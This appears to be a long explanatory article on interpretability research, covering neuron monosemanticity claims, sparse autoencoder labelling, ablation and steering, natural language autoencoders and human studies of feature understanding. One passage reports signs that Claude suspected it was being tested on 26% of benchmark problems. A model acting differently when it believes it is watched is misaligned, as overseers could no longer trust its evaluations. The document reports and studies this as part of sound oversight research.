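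Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. Cammarata had studied the model for thousands of hours, but spotted the pattern in about five seconds once he asked what single thing the pictures might share.

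"V shape" describes the neuron better than "cats and cars" because it also predicts how the neuron will respond to pictures that contain neither. It still has to explain the cat legs, and why the neuron responds much more strongly to a real cat than to a plain V. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

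For language models, he explains most remaining mixtures by "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron that detects one feature comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. He found that the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained words with "pr". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both examples in his newsletter, thezvi.

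The "pr" example is persuasive because anyone can decode an address and check. The "do it yourself" example is harder to judge. Each step in the chain is reasonable, but a long enough chain can connect almost any two things. To test the explanation, someone would have to say in advance which related concepts the neuron could also respond to and which would count against the explanation.

Cammarata's headline figures come from two models:

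| Figure | Model | What he counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | an automatic description predicts the neuron's activations well enough |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles | one main job, often with small related offshoots |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7% have two related functions, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand 2 to 4%.

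The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the rise doesn't measure progress on one scale. The 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, tested automatic descriptions of neurons. A neuron with one clear meaning failed if its description was poor, and the early tools often produced poor ones. In the new audit, a neuron can pass because its examples seem to share a meaning, even if that meaning doesn't accurately predict its activations. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is valuable, also says the two figures aren't directly comparable.

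The 70% figure is closer to a fair comparison because it concerns the same model. Sampling error for a sample of 500 is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the rise. A change of standard could explain part of it, and better tools could explain another part. Separating the two effects would require scoring the 2023 descriptions and the new ones with the same prediction test on the same neurons.

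Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look slightly better. If 90% of poles have one job, the share of neurons whose poles both have one job could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Even those neurons may do one job when their activation is positive and a different one when it is negative.

Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. He says that models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, give similar results, and he has promised the details in a technical companion paper. The essay alone gives outsiders little basis for checking how he distinguished one job from two.

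### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

He also doubts that knowing a neuron's main meaning is enough. The Hindustan Times reports his worry that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that the picture is complete. A neuron for pointed objects might have an entirely different role when it fires together with one for socks. HeadTopics attributes to him the related point that a full account has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

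A pole's main meaning could mislead if it describes only the strongest responses. Suppose a pole's activation is 10 on the 1% of inputs that fit its label and 1 on another 20% that don't. Averaged over all inputs, the first group contributes 0.1 and the second 0.2, so two-thirds of the activity falls outside the label. A person who looked only at the strongest examples would think the pole responded only to inputs that fit. Nobody has shown that this is typical, but an audit should measure how much activity falls outside the label.

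Cammarata thinks a complete map of the system may be easier to draw than a partial one, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those around it, as in a crossword. Searching directly for a vague concept such as "deception" may therefore be harder. But in a model with 1.1 million neurons, the 2 to 4% of poles that nobody understands would number about 45,000 to 90,000, which would leave large gaps in the map.

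Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, describes a model of that size, Qwen3.8-27B, quite differently. He looked for neurons that carry a pattern, such as a "tipping point", and neurons that carry a subject, such as ecology. Each set contained between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, and very few neurons carried only one pattern or subject. When he silenced the tipping-point neurons, the model could no longer name the pattern in a text on collapsing ecosystems but could still identify its subject as ecology. Nordfors counts any contribution to a pattern, whereas Cammarata looks for a neuron's main function, so both could be right. But Nordfors doesn't disclose how he chose the neurons, so the comparison is hard to settle.

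Cammarata's claim also concerns only neurons, and a language model has other parts. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, and attention moves information from one word to another. Before the essay appeared, Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicted on Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that each part would need a different tool. He thought neurons were already fairly tractable. In his example from a vision model, the feature for a rabbit takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another, so a single direction can't describe it.

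### What a group of neurons explains

In an experiment in Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After he removed a group of 18 neurons labeled "Lion King", it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The group clearly affects the answer, but the label "Lion King" could suggest more than the experiment supports.

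Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on smaller models. In the first, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with a strong effect on the answer and set them to zero, which cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from questions about other countries hardly changed the lead, because they were nearly constant from one question to the next. Someone who compared the 12 neurons only with random ones might have labelled them "capitals", but while the model depended on their constant signal, there was no sign that they contained anything about a specific capital such as Paris.

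The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" into the harder one. In three models from different families, the answer then began with the intermediate step, such as "Simba", for 26 of 32 questions. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect. Copying activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

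Yavuz then tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four to eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. A group that changes the answer is therefore not necessarily the group the model needs. These models have at most 1.7 billion weights, and Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's neurons, so the results don't refute the original experiment. Auditors still have good reason to ask for the same checks.

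Small groups of neurons also explain only some of what a model does. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used an automatic search to find thousands of such groups in Llama 3.1 8B, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests for both necessity and sufficiency, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of new prompts. The other 89.7% may involve larger groups, or small ones that the search missed.

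### Building the trace into the model

Like a concept bottleneck model, *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes reliance part of the design, but it does so with extracted features. It classifies images with a type of network in which, for any given image, the output is a weighted sum of the activations in an earlier layer, with nothing left over. It then places an SAE inside the network, so that the output becomes a sum over the SAE's features:

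output for a class = contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature *m*

An X-ray model of this kind might give pneumonia a score of 2.3, made up of 1.5 from one feature and 0.8 from another. The developer can trace each feature back to the pixels in the same way. The features need no labelled examples, and all classes share them. *FaCT* reports performance competitive with ordinary networks on ImageNet.

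The sum is exact, but its weights depend on the image. If someone erased whatever activates the second feature, the weight on the first could change too, and the score might not fall by 0.8. So the trace describes how the model reached this output but doesn't predict what it would do with a different image. *FaCT* also doesn't name the features, so the developer knows how much the second one contributed but not that it is the scanner's marker.

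## Checking a feature's label and its effect on the output

An extracted feature has no label, so someone has to write one and check whether it correctly describes what activates the feature. Recorded activations are enough for this check. Someone also has to test whether the feature affects the output, because a feature with an accurate label can still have no effect on it. This test requires changing the feature's activations and seeing whether the output changes.

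### Automatic labelling

An SAE can have millions of features, far more than people can read through, so developers usually get a language model to write the labels. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and proposes a short description.
2. A second language model, or another copy of the first, gets only the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active.
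3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the description a score.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to do this in 2023 for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 descriptions, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. (The 1.7% in Cammarata's comparison presumably reflects a lower cut-off.) The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 was prompted to generate counterexamples and revise its first attempt.

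Some neurons may have scored poorly because they have several meanings, or one meaning that people have no word for. But even a high score shows only that the label describes what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or might help it count sentences.

Developers now label SAE features in much the same way. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, GPT-4o mini labeled one feature from Llama 3.1 8B "instances of the phrase 'clean up' and related variations". The label is easy to read but hard to test, because it doesn't specify whether "cleanup crew" or "tidy up" should activate the feature.

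Many current tools replace the prediction of exact activations with simpler tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use three, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect label scores 1:

- Detection: a language model reads the label and a mixture of passages, and picks out the ones that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: it reads passages with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activated the feature.
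- Embedding: software converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how well similarity to the label separates activating passages from the rest.

### An invented check

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 passages through a model, and one feature is active, or fires, on 100 of them. A language model labels it "legal contract". The developer then has someone read all 10,000 passages and mark the legal contracts:

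| | Legal contract | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature is silent | 310 | 9,590 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

She can compare the label with the feature in two directions:

share of firings that the label fits = 90/100 = 90%

share of legal contracts on which the feature fires = 90/400 = 22.5%

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that match its label, and recall is the share of contracts on which the feature fires. Most of this feature's firings match its label, but it misses more than three-quarters of the contracts. An auditor who used it to find contracts would overlook 310 of them.

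The list of strongest examples includes only passages on which the feature fired, so it omits the 310 contracts that didn't activate it. It can also omit the ten passages that activated the feature but aren't contracts. If they activated it only weakly, the top 20 could all be contracts.

A detection test would hardly show the problem either, because it usually draws its silent passages at random, and only about 3% of the silent passages here are contracts. A judge who applied the label perfectly would sort 90% of the firing passages and 97% of the silent ones correctly, scoring about 0.93. Accuracy over the whole collection is even less useful. Predictions based on the label are correct for 9,680 passages, but always predicting silence would be correct for 9,900.

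To find the missing contracts, the developer has to search for passages that fit the label, whether or not the feature fires on them. The feature may respond only to leases, in which case she needs a narrower label. Or it may skip some contracts for no reason a label could express, for example because a more specific feature has absorbed part of the original feature.

### Testing a feature without its label

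Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two causes by leaving the label out. They show GPT-4.1 mini a set of 15 passages that activate a feature and ask for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. If the original passages were all leases, the new ones should be leases too, so if they don't activate the feature, an overly broad label can't be the reason. In early trials, automatic labels were sometimes too general, and adding them to the request made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

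The method was applied to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested did well. However, of the 1,347 with excellent labels (scores of at least 0.9), 82 (about 6%) had large gaps, firing on no more than half of the new passages. Among those 82 features, 23 fired on no more than a fifth.

Poor writing by GPT-4.1 mini is unlikely to explain why the passages failed to activate their features. The team mixed a small sample of 62 failed passages with real activating passages and unrelated ones, and people rated them without knowing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages.

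Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Absorption would produce this pattern, since a larger SAE has room for more specific features. The true share of features with gaps could be higher than 6%, because the method excludes rare features and those that depend on long passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

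A label can also score well when its feature has no clear meaning. Kim, Lee and colleagues studied 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B, each with labels from three language models. Three experts each spent about two hours and assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this estimate, the labels explained between 45% and 51% of the features well. Nearly all the others were noisy, meaning the passages that activated them had nothing recognisable in common.

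A rule based only on automatic measures classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and recognised only 10% as noisy. Experts recognised between 67% and 87% in their sessions. These percentages depend on a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate that about half the features are well explained is even rougher, because the classifier behind it was much less reliable than the experts' judgements.

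Reading labels one at a time isn't enough. In one pair of features, the first fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and the second fired only on "state". A label for each could be accurate, but someone would notice the arbitrary division between them only by reading the two sets of examples side by side.

Developers also use average label scores to compare whole SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE five times, changing only the random choices in the test. The label score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single scores could be noise. By that standard, the gap between 0.87 for partly random SAEs and 0.90 for trained ones is small but probably more than noise.

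A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check the scores of some other benchmarks against artificial activations with known features, but couldn't check label scores this way because they need real text, which the artificial data don't have. The label score also couldn't distinguish four similar SAE designs, because differences between training runs and between stages of training obscured the differences between designs.

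### Turning activations into free text

Instead of labelling features one at a time, a language model can describe a whole set of activations in a paragraph. Earlier methods trained it on questions about activations whose answers researchers already knew. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, turns activations into text. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards text that leads to a close match, which the team measures as the share of variation explained:

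share explained = 1 − average of (distance between *h* and rebuilt *h*)² / average of (distance between *h* and mean *h*)²

A score of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. Both copies first learn from summaries of the preceding text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. An SAE also rebuilds activations, but it uses features that still need labels, whereas the code here is already in English.

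Written explanations can suggest causes that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are better evidence than the explanations, which helped the team decide where to look.

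The reward in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does not require explanations to be true. One explanation of a rhyme about a carrot includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anyone can catch such an error by comparing the explanation with the prompt.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) quantified this comparison in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A language model splits each explanation into separate claims, checks each one against the text the target model had read, and must quote the passage that supports or contradicts it. For the four sets of natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for public models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

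Yet the same explanations contained a lot of information. Another language model, given only an explanation, picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. An invented claim may still carry information about the source. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offered the surnames "Gellell" and "Ellzell", which are wrong but resemble the real name and so could still help the reconstructor.

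An unsupported claim can still be true. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of the carrot rhyme, which ends in "grab it", the explanations mentioned a rabbit. A strict comparison with the prompt would count this against them because the prompt contained no rabbit, but the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". Lek and colleagues accept that they measured whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim correctly describes the model's computation.

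In three autoencoders trained by Anthropic's method, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as the rebuilt activations got closer to the originals, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide to accuracy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stronger test, in which researchers started one autoencoder off with implausible claims. After training, it explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder. But a language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary one's.

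Part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows this to east or west is informative but earns no extra reward, because the two directions cancel out and the best single guess is no closer on average. Lek and colleagues designed a reward that also counts how well the text narrows the range of possible activations. In their tests, the explanations stayed about as useful and unsupported claims increased less during training, but this reward still doesn't require claims to be true.

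Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. Anthropic found signs in the explanations that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic reduced these signs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that such checks show some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But the results would be the same if that state tracked only how artificial a prompt looks, in which case "Claude suspects a test" would be the wrong description.

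One way to check whether an explanation does more than summarize the text is to test it on facts that the researchers know but the text doesn't state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays whose writers each have one of nine native languages. The writer's native language is known, but a summary of the essay would not include it.

Another check is to edit the explanation and see whether the output changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrot" with "cheese" in an explanation of the rhyme, and changed related words to match. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that something the explanation captured affects the rhyme, though not that every sentence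 in it is right.

### Ablation, patching and steering

That experiment changed the model's activations and measured the effect on its output. The same can be done for a single feature. Let *h* be the activations of a layer, *F*(*h*) the model's score for a particular answer, and Δ the change someone makes:

effect = average over inputs of [*F*(*h* + Δ) − *F*(*h*)]

If *z* is the feature's strength on an input and *d* is its direction, the three usual changes are:

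- ablation, which removes the feature: Δ = −*z* × *d*
- activation patching, which gives the feature the strength *z*′ that it had on another input: Δ = (*z*′ − *z*) × *d*
- steering, which adds an amount *c* that the experimenter chooses: Δ = *c* × *d*

Patching can also copy a whole layer's activations from one input to another. Some steering experiments hold a feature at a fixed strength instead of adding a fixed amount to its activation. Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature when it got Claude 3 Sonnet to identify itself as the bridge.

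Ablating the same feature on the same question could give a different result. Asking Claude what it looks like doesn't mention a bridge, so the feature is presumably inactive. If so, *z* is 0 and removing the feature changes nothing. Steering shows what the model can do with a direction, even if the feature contributes nothing to this answer. Ablation measures that contribution. A developer who wants to know whether the model relies on the feature should start by ablating it on questions about the bridge.

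Even then, the result can mislead her in several ways. One is that features overlap. Suppose the directions for "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" each have length 1, and moving one unit along the first also moves the activations 0.8 units along the second. Adding 10 to the bridge feature then raises the reading for San Francisco by 8. If the model starts to write about cable cars, the increase along the San Francisco direction may be the main cause. To check, she should also steer with the San Francisco feature and compare the outputs.

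A backup path can hide a feature's contribution. Suppose the bridge feature adds 5 to the score for "San Francisco" when someone asks where the bridge is. Suppose also that a later part of the model makes up any shortfall below 4:

score = bridge + max(0, 4 − bridge)

The score is normally 5, all of it from the bridge feature. After the developer ablates that feature, the backup supplies 4, so the score falls by only 1 and the feature looks unimportant. If the developer also holds the backup at its usual value of 0, the score falls by the full 5. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that found a similar effect in a real language model. When researchers removed attention components, later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs.

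Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty. When a mouse prepares a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts that movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either test alone could easily have misled them about where the brain stores the plan.

Changing a feature too much can create effects that never occur in normal use. Suppose the bridge feature never exceeds 10, and a later neuron computes max(0, bridge − 20). That neuron normally outputs 0. Setting the feature to 100 raises the neuron's output to 80, which may change the model's output dramatically. The dramatic result of the Golden Gate experiment could therefore depend partly on computations the model doesn't ordinarily use. Small changes within the feature's normal range may produce less memorable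 output, but they are better evidence of the feature's usual effect.

Zero can also be an unnatural value for an activation, as it was for Yavuz's 12 neurons, whose activations hardly varied between questions about capitals. Patching avoids this problem by using activations from a second input, but the result can depend on which input the experimenter chooses and how she measures the output, so she should report more than one version.

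### Activations don't predict effects

Developers who skip these experiments and choose features whose activations go with a behaviour may pick some that barely affect it or work against it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the phrase "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 features for the task. Ablating the top-ranked one barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

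Ordinary inputs show how a model's output responds only to changes that occur in those inputs. Suppose a second feature, *B*, has a strength of 0 in every prompt a developer has collected. One model's output is *A*, and another's is *A* + 3*B*. Both give identical outputs on all her prompts, so she cannot use correlations or probes to tell them apart. But steering *B* up by 1 changes nothing in the first model and adds 3 to the output of the second. Guo and colleagues prove that, unless something rules out models like the second, observations of this kind cannot determine the size or sign of the effect.

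Their own tests were close to this situation. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activations within a group could vary in at most ten independent directions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those ten directions.

A developer with access to the weights can estimate the effect from the gradient instead:

effect ≈ average over inputs of [Δ · ∇*F*(*h*)]

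Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with those of linear probes in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probes did so in 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the probes read only the last position in the prompt, so they predicted no change when a feature was active only at earlier positions.

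They also prove that the gap between the probe's prediction and the gradient estimate has exactly three parts:

- The probe fits one straight line across all prompts, while the model's response may curve.
- The probe may credit a feature with the effect of something else that varies along with it.
- The feature may be strongest on prompts where the output is least sensitive to it.

The San Francisco feature is correlated with the bridge feature. It is often active in texts about the bridge, so someone using a probe could mistakenly attribute the San Francisco feature's effects to the bridge feature.

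The gradient describes only small changes and can be badly wrong for large ones. In the backup example, it predicts that ablation will lower the score by 5, but the score actually falls by 1. For the neuron that stays inactive below 20, it predicts no effect. The gradient is therefore a good way to choose which features to test, but the developer still has to ablate them.

### Tests of a whole SAE

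If a developer replaces a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and then removes a feature, the output may also change because the reconstruction lost information the model uses. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measure the loss. They collect the features that appear in one sample of text, run the model on rebuilt activations that use only those features, and derive a limit on the original model's average error:

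original error ≤ error with rebuilt activations + average gap + (largest possible gap × share of inputs that need other features)

The average gap is the typical difference in error between the original model and the model with rebuilt activations. Suppose the error with rebuilt activations is 5 bits per token, the average gap is 0.5, the largest possible gap is 15, and 2% of inputs need other features. The limit is then 5 + 0.5 + (0.02 × 15) = 5.8 bits, plus a margin for the size of the sample. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have an error of about 15.6 bits.

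Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a limit as informative if it is below the error of uniform guessing, and they obtained informative limits for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, later layers gave much tighter limits than early ones. But a limit of 14 bits would also count as informative, so the test is weak. The limit also applies to the SAE as a whole, so swapping the labels on two features would not change it. This is consistent with their claim, which does not cover the meaning of single features.

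Benchmarks built on ablation can be misleading. Chanin examined two. One trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then ablates the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The other ablates the features that matter most to one probe and checks that other probes are affected less. When 500 features were ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs were trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark. Both also measure the effect on a probe, so even a good score would not show what the model itself relies on.

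### From an effect to a role

Even a clean ablation shows only that a feature matters, not what it does. Hu and colleagues distinguish the information a model represents, the information it uses, and the role a component plays in the computation. Probes provide evidence of the first, and ablation provides evidence of the second. They give the example of the zebra finch, which stops singing when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disrupted other regions that depend on the silenced one, which made the silenced region's own role easy to misread.

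They recommend stating in advance what a component is supposed to do, then choosing a test on which rival accounts disagree. For the Golden Gate feature, one account might be that it helps the model recall facts about the bridge, and another that it sets the topic of the text. Both are compatible with a model that calls itself the bridge when the feature is ten times too strong. If the feature helps with recall, ablating it should damage answers about the bridge's location or colour, but a story about the bridge should stay on topic. If it sets the topic, ablating it should make the story drift to other subjects, but the model should still correctly answer a direct question about the bridge's colour.

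## Testing whether people understand a feature

A correct label can still be useless to the person reading it, like the "asthma" label that two nurses applied differently to the same patients. Researchers can test whether people understand a feature by showing them an explanation, such as a label or a set of examples, and having them predict how the feature will respond to new inputs. Asking people whether the explanation seems clear is quicker, but they can find it clear and still predict badly.

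### Ratings and predictions

In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used ratings to test a system that finds the five detectors that contributed most to an image classifier's answer. GPT-4o then names each detector from example images and explains its part in the answer. Twenty-one volunteers judged the explanations for eight photographs. In 78% of ratings, they agreed that the description matched a pattern in the example images; in 61%, that it identified the highlighted part of the photograph; and in 65%, that the explanation was useful for understanding the answer.

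One detector seemed to respond to "wooden cylindrical objects", such as matchsticks lying side by side. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, the highlighted area was the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and often come with cheeseburgers. A volunteer could reasonably call this explanation useful and still not know whether the detector would respond to a picket fence or to a single log. The questionnaire had no prediction task, so the 65% is evidence that people liked the explanations but not that they could use them.

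Raters can also check labels against inputs. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common method is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. Raters then never see inputs that fit the label but don't strongly activate the neuron, just as the list of strongest examples for the "legal contract" feature leaves out the contracts it misses. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how well a label describes a neuron's activations across all inputs. Individual raters make mistakes, so the team combines several ratings statistically, which cuts the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy to about a fifth.

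### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether people could predict which images activate a detector. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one of InceptionV1's detectors and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

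The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were images generated by feature visualisation. When the examples were real photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants found the right image, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

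In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), 323 online participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted which cover would change a detector's activation less. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports that generated images helped in both studies, but no more than real photographs did.

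Zimmermann and colleagues then gave the two-photograph test to more than 1,900 online participants, using 767 neurons and detectors from nine image models. People scored about 80% on each model when the examples were photographs. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old.

That 80% came from the easiest version of the test, in which one of the two new photographs was among the most activating in the collection and the other among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply, and were close to chance when the examples were generated images. A neuron's high score on the easy version also didn't reliably predict a high score on the harder one. So people may recognise the images that activate a feature most strongly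 without being able to predict how it responds to ordinary ones, which an operator would see far more often.

### Right answers by elimination

Another weakness of the test is that participants can sometimes choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the detector responds to. This may explain some of the correct choices that surprised Borowski and colleagues. For example, if the images that hardly activate a detector show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can rule that photograph out and choose the other.

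Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. For two of the nine models, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what the detector responds to, and kept the images that hardly activated it. People should then have scored 50% if the test measured only their understanding of what activates the detector. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, over 1,840 trials, both too far above 50% to be luck.

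In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had looked slightly easier to understand. Subtracting the control scores reverses the order:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain from informative examples | 23 points | 26 points |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 58% | 57% |

Colin and colleagues give the second gain as 27 points, presumably from unrounded scores. The last row corrects for elimination in another way, by accounting for how much each model could gain above its control score, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. By this measure, the two models are level. The control gives good reason to ignore ResNet-50's original three-point lead, but it is weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

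### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two new tasks. They first trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, so that people would judge extracted features instead of polysemantic neurons. Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from photographs with category labels (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

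To compare similar features across models, the team chose 559 photographs and, for each one, took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For every feature, participants saw a generated image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. In the "where" task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the "what" task, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

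The team recruited about 440 people online and collected more than 15,000 responses. They analysed about 13,400 of these, from the 377 people who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and finished in a normal time.

The score for a click depends on the new photograph's heatmap. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap with values up to the one at the clicked point, and *m* the share with values up to the heatmap's average:

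score = 0.5 × *p*/*m*, if *p* is less than *m*

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the heatmap is below its average value. If someone clicks on a point with a higher value than 95% of the heatmap, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.875, or about 88 out of 100. A click on a point of average value scores 50, whether the feature is active in one spot or all over the picture.

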